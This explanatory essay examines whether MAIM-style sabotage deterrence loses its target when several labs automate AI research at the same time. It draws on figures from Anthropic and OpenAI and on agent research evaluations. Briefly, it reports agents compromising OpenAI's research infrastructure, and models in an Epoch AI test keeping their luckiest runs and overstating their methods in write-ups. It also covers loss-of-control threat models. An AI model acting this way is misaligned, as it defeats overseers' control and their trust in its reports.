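# Simultaneous Crossing of an AI Research Automation Threshold by Many Labs and States

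## What is the automation trigger, and what is it supposed to deter?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM depends on an automation trigger, a stated level or form of AI-run AI research that should draw a hostile response from rival states once a project reaches it. Most of the literature calls this a red line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose the full automation of AI research as the trigger. One objection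 is that many labs might reach that point at about the same time, in which case the trigger would not single out any of them.

### Why a state might sabotage a rival's project

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the argument as a dilemma. A state that builds a superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and undermines every state's security, including its own, if it loses control. Rivals have reason to stop the project in both cases, and they have to act before it succeeds.

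The worry is that a state that keeps control of its AI would gain a decisive lead, large enough to let it dominate even nuclear-armed rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they put more weight on speed. A state with vastly better AI could develop and field each new weapon before anyone else could counter the last one. They argue that promises of restraint would not help much, since an American assurance of peaceful use would do little to reassure Russia. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts AI could overturn nuclear deterrence, because he thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence. They add that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick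 to shoot in a crisis. Mistaken fear would also be enough for MAIM, which depends only on governments being afraid.

Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, is a different worry because it gives nobody an advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe a state with a decisive lead as one that could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. A superintelligence that escaped control might take the top position instead. Allies of the state that carelessly let it escape would then be in as much danger as that state's enemies.

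Governments may not act on these fears. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70% likely). The second is that China, if it expects this, attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States, if both of these happen, backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The probabilities are one analyst's guesses, but they are an example of how someone can take the logic of MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail more often than not.

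The attacks, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call maiming attacks, form an escalation ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the steps: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side chances to back down and lets the deterrer, the state that makes the threat, find out whether a milder attack is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja think the milder attacks are readily achievable, because most labs have lax security and their data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily underground.

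Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, the deterrer strikes a project that has not yet hurt anyone, which makes the trigger harder to define. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. AI development contains no such event, so the deterrer has to choose a point along the way and declare that it will strike any project that reaches it.

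### Intelligence recursion

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set the trigger at what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development by a large population of AIs. In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. The copies, working around the clock, would in theory supply as much labour as a million human researchers. Progress may speed up by much less than that, since experiments take time and chips are scarce. But even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into one year.

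A recursion differs from ordinary fast research because the AIs it produces do the next round of research, which yields better AIs again. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could stretch a gap of months into one that the follower never closes. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and they say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They also think a recursion is a likely way to lose control, because the AIs would have broad licence to design their successors with very little human supervision. Both of the fears behind MAIM therefore apply to a recursion, which is the main reason for making it the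 trigger.

Hendrycks described the trigger more concretely in a social media post that MIRI's critique quotes, as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a recursion to last months and thinks rivals could notice and disrupt it. The 2025 proposal also listed expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities, and other writers have suggested other triggers, but the proposal's defenders keep returning to automated research.

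The definition excludes human research that AI merely helps. Suppose an engineer asks an agent tool, an AI product that carries out multi-step work with little direction, to write some code and run an experiment overnight. If she reads the results in the morning and decides what to try next, that is assisted research. If another AI reads the results, picks the next experiment and hands it on, and nobody at the company makes the choices any more, the lab has a recursion, or a small piece of one. There are many arrangements in between, such as her approving every plan, one in fifty, or only the monthly budget. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

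Abecassis expects the speedup that AI gives researchers to rise smoothly, so a state could move toward recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Delaney, another critic, also calls the line fuzzy and continuous. A sharper definition could be a worse measure of the danger. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research were a good idea, and one said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. For example, a cap of 1,000 AI researchers per lab would be easy to state, but a lab with 900 much better ones would comply and might be far more dangerous than a lab with 1,100 mediocre ones.

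Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even if the threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat tied to a term as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which has many competing definitions) would not shape anyone's expectations. They claim only that a trigger can start out rough and that states can refine it through talks, or through small attacks if talks fail. This limited claim seems right, since people obey many laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct without setting a numerical limit.

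### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an act by making the act less attractive. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally well enough to repel an invasion. Punishment threatens further harm, such as economic sanctions against an invader, so that the rival would regret the act even if it succeeded. Ruining a training run with a cyberattack is denial, while attacking a rival's ports because it would not stop the run is punishment. MAIM relies mostly on denial, though the top of its escalation ladder is plainly punishment.

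A little arithmetic shows how much denial has to achieve on its own. Let superintelligence be worth 100 to the state that builds it, let holding back be worth 10, and let a wrecked project be a loss of 5. (The numbers are invented.) If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, then pressing on is worth

100(1 − *p*) − 5*p*

and this falls below 10 only when *p* is greater than 6/7, or about 86%. The bigger the prize, the closer to certain the sabotage has to be. Now add a punishment that costs the state 50 whether or not the sabotage works. The required *p* drops to about 38%.

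MIRI's critique gives reasons to doubt that sabotage could reach the higher figure. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis concludes that maiming attacks would delay a project rather than stop it, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

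Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is worth making even if it would not stop a determined state. If a state expects sabotage when it attempts a recursion and less trouble when it uses slower methods, it has a reason to prefer the slower methods. In the arithmetic above, this raises the value of holding back. If holding back is worth 40 rather than 10, because the state can go on building useful AI, sabotage needs to work only about 57% of the time to deter the state. The reply assumes that there is a worthwhile stopping point short of the trigger, and that a state that stops there will not be attacked.

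Abecassis collects the requirements of successful deterrence into a checklist. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. Nobody can carry out the unwanted act without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The other side believes that the deterrer is able to carry out its threat.
5. The other side believes that the deterrer is willing to do so.
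6. The threatened cost is greater than what the other side stands to gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern the red line, and MIRI's critique treats them as the weakest part of MAIM. The monitoring plan is also circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't threaten sabotage over a recursion unless it can detect one, and it may need inspections to do that.

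### Which act, when, and against whom

When a state announces a trigger, it specifies which act it forbids, when it will respond, and whom it will respond against. Most of the debate has been about the forbidden act, because that is the part that is hard to define.

Until a project crosses the line, its rivals are not obliged to attack it, and its owners can carry on with ordinary AI work in reasonable safety. Once it crosses, every week of waiting may be dangerous. Abecassis objects that a trigger set at the start of a recursion is as late as a trigger could be, and that the recursion might finish before anyone responded. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years between a recursion and superintelligence, and suggest that better transparency would allow earlier triggers if that proved to be too little time.

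Who bears the response has been discussed much less, probably because the answer is obvious in familiar cases. A missile launch identifies the country that fired it. The American threat over the power grid is vague about how much damage is too much, but its target is whoever did the damage. The checklist also assumes one deterrer and one deterred party, and its open questions are about what passes between them. With an automation trigger, the target depends on where the projects stand in the race. "We will sabotage whoever automates AI research" identifies a single project only if exactly one has done so, which the wording of the threat does not guarantee.

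To deter, a threat needs a target, meaning a project or state that can avoid the penalty by holding back. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to shape Cold War thinking about deterrence, held that the other side must believe the threatened pain depends on what it does. If a state expects the same attack whether or not it holds back, the threat gives it no reason to do so.

A MAIM threat also has two targets, a company and its government. MIRI's critique assumes that the US and Chinese governments would each try to deter the other, while private firms, including competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, drive development. A maiming attack would therefore hit a company's data centre, while the demand to stop would go to a government, which would have to pass it on to a company it may not control. Washington might not want to pass it on. Abecassis suggests that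 governments may let their firms continue for fear that interfering would spoil their own chance of winning.

Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, but admits that this fits China better than the United States, where many independent companies make the key decisions. Delaney defends the simplification by arguing that Washington would probably control the companies more tightly once Chinese attacks began. That is plausible. If only one American company had started a recursion, Beijing could name the project, and Washington could shut it down or defend it. If Beijing's demand named no company, Washington would first have to work out which firms Beijing wanted it to stop.

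## Why would a simultaneous crossing leave deterrence without a target?

Beijing could hardly single out one company as a target if several American firms and one or two Chinese firms had all started recursions in the same few months. Critics of MAIM have come close to this objection, but nobody seems to have stated it in full. The version below combines points that Wildeford and Delaney, Abecassis and Schelling made for other purposes. A deterrer's response time is how long it needs to detect a crossing, decide what to do and act. A crossing is simultaneous when several developers pass the trigger within one response time of each other, even if not on the same day.

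1. Commercial agent tools spread until every leading developer has good ones.
2. The tools carry each leading developer toward the automation trigger.
3. The developers cross the trigger within one response time of each other.
4. A trigger that every leading developer has crossed does not distinguish any of them from the rest.
5. A threat that does not distinguish between developers gives none of them a reason to hold back.
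6. Therefore, in a simultaneous crossing, the threat deters nobody.

### Where the premises come from

Abecassis observes in MIRI's critique that frontier capabilities "advance in broad, general ways", so a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it. If it trains a model to be the best in the world at programming, the model will probably be better at AI research too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed described a path from coding help to autonomous research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D" (machine learning research and development). A company and its competitors can therefore all approach the trigger in the ordinary course of selling coding tools.

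Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons to expect the crossings to fall close together. AI may advance without a sudden jump, and China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A six-month gap counts as simultaneous only if the response time is at least that long. Hendrycks made a similar point to Lawfare, a national security publication, when he argued against an American crash programme to build superintelligence first because "we can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other". This is awkward for MAIM, because a smaller gap between rivals makes a race look worse and deterrence more attractive, but also makes the rivals more likely to cross together.

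The premise about commercial spread is less secure, since many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expect developers to keep their best research tools to themselves. The objection could still hold, because six companies with equally good private tools would reach the trigger together.

### Why a sharper line would not help

This objection is easy to confuse with the complaints that the trigger is vague or that progress toward it is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney make both complaints, and like Abecassis they warn of salami slicing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrated the tactic with a child whose parent has told it not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, stands up, wades about at the same depth, and then goes a little deeper. Before long the parent is calling to it not to swim out of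 sight. Schelling thought a deterrer could discourage this by sometimes reacting, unpredictably, to trespasses it might have let pass.

Both complaints are about where one party stands relative to the line. Suppose both were resolved. Every AI company has a sealed meter that counts the research decisions people make, and a red light on the roof comes on when the count has been zero for thirty days. Every government can see the lights and agrees on what they mean. In October, the lights come on at six companies. Nobody can claim that the line was unclear or that a company crossed it unnoticed, but the deterrer still faces six offenders, and the rule gives it no basis for threatening one rather than another.

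If one project is two years ahead of everyone else, its rivals may never agree on the day it crossed the threshold, but they know which project to worry about. So Hendrycks and Khoja may well be right that rough thresholds can deter, and the objection that a simultaneous crossing leaves deterrence without a target would still stand. Their power-grid example works because a state that leaves the grid alone can expect not to be attacked.

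The three objections are related. If AI improves gradually, nobody is likely to pull far ahead, and the crossings will tend to bunch together. A vague threshold makes them look even closer together, because a deterrer that can date each crossing only to within a few months will have trouble telling who crossed first.

### How a threat to everyone can fail

Many threats cover everyone and still deter, so the premise that an undiscriminating threat gives nobody a reason to hold back is too strong as it stands. If a fishing authority threatens to fine any boat that goes out before the season opens, the boats may stay in harbour because each skipper expects a fine only for going out. Under MAIM, states could threaten every developer in the same way, provided that each developer expected better treatment if it held back.

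Schelling argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it comes with an assurance, usually unspoken, that someone who stops won't be shot. Without that assurance the threat can backfire, since an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a state's threats believable tend to make its promises of restraint less believable. For example, a state that had planted malware in every AI data centre in a rival country would have shown that it could carry out its threat, but the companies there would have little reason to think that their own restraint would protect them. Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's page on the book, and Pauly argues that coercion often fails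 because targets fear punishment even if they comply.

The invented numbers used earlier (100 for superintelligence, 10 for holding back, a loss of 5 for a wrecked project) can show how much the promise matters. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage wrecks the project of a developer that crosses, and *q* the chance that it wrecks the project of a developer that holds back. Then

crossing is worth 100 − 105*p*

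holding back is worth 10 − 15*q*

If *p* is 90% and *q* is zero, crossing is worth 5.5 and the developer holds back. Once *q* rises above 30%, holding back is worth less than 5.5 and the developer crosses. If sabotage is equally likely either way, crossing is better by 90(1 − *p*), so indiscriminate sabotage deters nobody unless it is certain to succeed. (The prize stays at 100 here however many rivals reach it, which a defender of MAIM would dispute on the grounds that only the gap between rivals is dangerous.)

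A simultaneous crossing could upset this calculation by raising *q*, lowering *p*, or making restraint worth less than 10. These are three versions of the objection, and each needs a different remedy.

*The deterrer cannot tell whom to hit.* In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold wrote that at least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models in August 2025 and that their work was somewhat decentralized. He worries about false alarms, such as an attack on a country that was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. If half of the dozen labs had crossed and the deterrer did not know which, a company that had held back might lose its data centre anyway, so *q* would be high. Inspections could lower *q*, but perhaps not for long, because developers keep extending a model's abilities after training, in ways that Abecassis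 says they cannot entirely foresee.

*The deterrer cannot hit everyone.* Suppose it knows which six companies have crossed but can attack only two, which it picks at random. If nine attacks in ten succeed, each company faces a 30% chance of losing its project. Crossing is then worth 68.5, and holding back is still worth 10. If only one company had crossed, the same forces would have given it a 90% chance of losing its project, enough to deter it. The fishing authority would have a similar problem if it owned one patrol boat and the whole fleet sailed. More weapons might help in this case, but better intelligence would not.

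*The deterrer has crossed the line itself.* Under MAIM as Abecassis describes it, each state limits AI development at home and threatens to sabotage it abroad. If American companies were running recursions while Washington threatened Chinese companies for doing the same, officials in Beijing would take the threat as a demand to fall behind. Restraint would then be worth much less than 10 to them. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether anyone could risk holding back if everyone else were fully unleashing superintelligence.

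A deterrer in this position would also struggle to justify an attack publicly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the world treats training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, after which states could easily justify disrupting a rival's "unilateral efforts" to get ahead. A state whose own companies were doing the same thing would find that justification harder to make.

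However, hypocrisy does not always ruin a threat. Wildeford and Delaney mention in a footnote that building nuclear weapons is a red line for states outside the official nuclear club, though the members keep their own. But a state can enforce a double standard more easily when it is well ahead, and a simultaneous crossing puts it level with the states it is threatening. A state with no advanced projects would not have this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI programme, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

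### One secret project, or six companies

Suppose a government has built an AI project at a secret underground site, and in March the project begins to run without human researchers. No other developer is close. Because of the secrecy, a rival's spies don't find out until May. The site may be hard to damage, and the rival may well act too late, but it knows whom to threaten. It can demand that work at the site stop by a certain date, and the government can avoid an attack by complying.

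The date matters because the work has already begun. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from what he called compellence, which makes someone act. He thought a threat meant to stop something already under way resembled compellence in some ways. Such threats need a deadline, and the side making them may have to move first. So even if only one lab or state were about to cross the threshold, stopping it would be harder than the word "deterrence" suggests, though the threat would have a target.

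Now suppose that four American and two Chinese companies cross between September and November, using similar agent tools, and that Beijing needs four months to confirm a crossing and prepare a response. If it starts with the first American crossing in September, it is ready in January, when all six companies are running recursions. If it threatens only the company that crossed first, the other three American companies carry on. If it threatens all four, Washington has to stop all of them while the two Chinese companies continue. Beijing also cannot say that automating AI research is intolerable in itself, because Chinese companies are doing it too.

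Beijing may have a single target, the United States, if Washington can order all four American companies to stop. Two parties would then have crossed rather than six, and Beijing could make one demand of one government. But it would still be asking Washington to give up something that China was keeping. And if Washington could not control the companies, or if two of the six were in Europe, the number of companies would matter again.

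The threat may also weaken before anyone crosses. In July all six companies could still hold back, but if each expects the other five to cross by winter, it will doubt that Beijing or Washington can punish them all and will see little point in being the only one to wait. Mowshowitz notes that a regime in which everyone holds back needs a limited number of frontier actors, but doesn't say how many. Each company has to predict what both governments and the other five companies will do, while the government with the secret site has to predict only what its rival will do.

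## Do commercial agent tools bring every leading developer to the same level of automation?

The six companies in that example cross within a few months of each other, using similar agent tools. But the leading developers do not need to buy tools from one another. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, which runs on Claude models, and OpenAI's researchers use Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models. Both companies also sell these tools. If the two approach the trigger together, it will be mainly because they are building the same kind of system at the same time. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, matters more for the companies that trail them. So far, it has given developers who can pay much of the ability to automate the engineering side of AI research, but rather little of the ability to automate the rest.

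### How much of their own work the leaders have automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) gives the most detailed figures. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, which the company thinks is somewhat high.

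Favaro and Clark also cite a trend in task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve hours a year after that. The last increase works out to one doubling every four months, compared with one every seven months in the earlier trend. Anthropic sold all three models, so unlike the code figures, which reflect one company's habits, this trend reflects what a customer could buy.

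OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total was still below the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agent-workdays are a poor guide to output, though, because eight hours of running time counts as one workday whether the agent does an hour of human work or a month of it.

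Heavy use of agent tools does not show that a developer has automated its research. OpenAI found that median use of Codex in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Over the same period, it also rose 32-fold in customer support, which does not do AI research.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached a threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic says it has not. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities and judge the results, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. Google's position looks similar. FutureSearch, a forecasting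 company, reports that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google's own thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. The companies' figures are a poor basis for ranking them, because a share of code and a ratio of workdays measure different things.

Chinese developers have the same ambition. Luo Fuli, who leads development of the MiMo model at the phone maker Xiaomi, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, and that developers could already see an actionable path to it. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported the speech and wrote that leading Chinese companies were beginning to raise the subject. Luo was making a forecast to policymakers and investors, a setting that rewards confidence. The forecast doesn't show how much of Xiaomi's research is now done by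 agents, and it can't be generalized to Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba or Tencent, which have their own models and chip supplies.

### How automation reaches other developers

The quickest way to automate AI research is to buy commercial tools. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of their AI agents a rented computer, the general-purpose agent framework OpenClaw, GPU time and $3,000 in Anthropic credit. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. The team had to fix one bug in the framework by hand. Several team members work at Princeton University, and none needed a leading lab's private tools.

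How much a buyer gains depends on which model it can get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but it gives a rough idea of what a lab would lose if it could get only an older model while its competitors used a new one.

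Sellers and governments can also block access to these tools. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 26 June 2026 that a US export-control directive had taken Anthropic's Fable 5 off the public market, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners". Other developers could then buy neither company's newest model. Anthropic's later Fable models are on general sale, but Chinese developers can't count on getting them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that the US government and American AI companies were tightening Chinese access to chips and to tokens, the units of text by which companies sell use of their models.

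Nobody can take back an open-weight model in this way, because its developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. Users can run it privately and alter it. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so they help universities and smaller companies more than the leaders. An open-weight release won't move a developer across the trigger if that developer already has a better model of its own.

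In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, which lets it imitate a model it could not have built. Z.AI, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, seems to have relied on this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and had missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. If the account is right, American companies have learned to obstruct distillation well enough to contribute to the delay. Z.AI meanwhile released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, and says that a new design lets it match models around three or four times its size, so a company that can't use distillation may still reach a similar level by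 its own methods.

Published methods spread more freely than models do. Kirgis and colleagues list a program called Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly alters the training code of a small model and checks whether the score improves. OpenRSI, an open project whose partners include the University of Washington and UC Berkeley, goes further by turning well-known open model-development projects into exercises for research agents and scoring the agents against the human recipe they started from. Any company can read these methods, including one that cannot buy Claude.

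Researchers who change jobs spread unpublished knowledge. A researcher may have to leave her code behind, but she remembers which experiments failed, how her old team divided work among its agents and where the agents needed supervision. That could save her new employer a good deal of computing. There is little public evidence on how much automation has spread through staff moves or theft. Unlike the other channels, theft could deliver a model whose developer refuses to release it. A thief who obtained the parameters would have the model itself rather than an imitation, but would still need the chips to run it.

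### What slows the spread

Anthropic's researchers were using Claude Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company surveyed them about it. In April, Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, according to Epoch AI's June review of its hacking abilities. The public could not buy a model of the same class until 9 June, when Fable 5 came out with added safeguards. Anthropic therefore had a research tool for more than two months that its competitors could not freely buy.

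The tool was a strong one for some kinds of research. When Anthropic prepares to release a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Favaro and Clark warn that these multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would not speed up by anything like as much.)

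OpenAI also has models that outsiders can't use, and it credits one of them with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A company that can keep its best model for mathematics in-house can do the same with its best model for AI research, and has a stronger commercial reason to.

A developer's own precautions can slow it down while its rivals carry on. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it under tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on Astra to more secure systems.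 The next week, the computing used for Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59%, although extra work on other models offset about 85% of the fall. A research system that a company's own agents can compromise may also be vulnerable to theft by a foreign intelligence service.

Unequal computing power is probably the most durable of these brakes, since buying an agent tool doesn't give a lab more chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define an intelligence recursion as requiring a large population of AIs. Suppose two labs have the same model, but one can run 10,000 copies of it and the other only 200. The second lab could remove every human from its research and still have too few AIs for the intelligence recursion they were worried about.

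The agents also need chips for their experiments. One run of OpenRSI's largest sample exercise takes 20,864 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $63,000, and an agent that works by trial and error may need dozens of runs. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Favaro and Clark expect that if AI systems ever build their own successors, the supply of computing power would largely determine how fast they do so.

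American policy is widening this inequality. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses a gap in the export controls that let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which issued the rule, said it was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions.

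The Business Times reported that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes the worst case. The rule requires licences but does not ban every sale. If it works, the two Chinese companies in the earlier example would cross the threshold later, while the four American companies could still cross close together.

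### Why good tools have not yet produced a recursion

Kirgis and colleagues found that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could do the engineering but produced poor research. They gave the agents six days to answer the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. An author from each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

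Both human reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims when they should have changed the experiments.

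This result is limited because there were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for taking a particular side in the debate over self-improving AI. However, the team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nearly all of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Their predictions were too pessimistic about the engineering, so the team does not seem to have simply found what it wanted to find.

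The most useful result for the diffusion premise comes from repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex in place of Claude and OpenClaw, which reproduced nearly all of the same failures. The two companies' models had similar strengths and gaps, which suggests that the leading developers are at roughly the same stage. It also means that switching suppliers would not have moved anyone past the automation threshold.

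*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training technique. Post-training is the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that technique too recently for either model to have been trained on it.

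On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and their write-ups made the methods sound better than they were. A lab that removed people from the process would need another way to catch these problems.

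Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published technique, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. A lab that has a published paper and a good agent may therefore still need a capable researcher to make the method work. Engineering skill alone is not enough, because an agent can run every experiment on a list and still not get a difficult method to perform well.

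Later models have not closed the gap. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In June, METR (2026) had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. These findings are unlikely to hold for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

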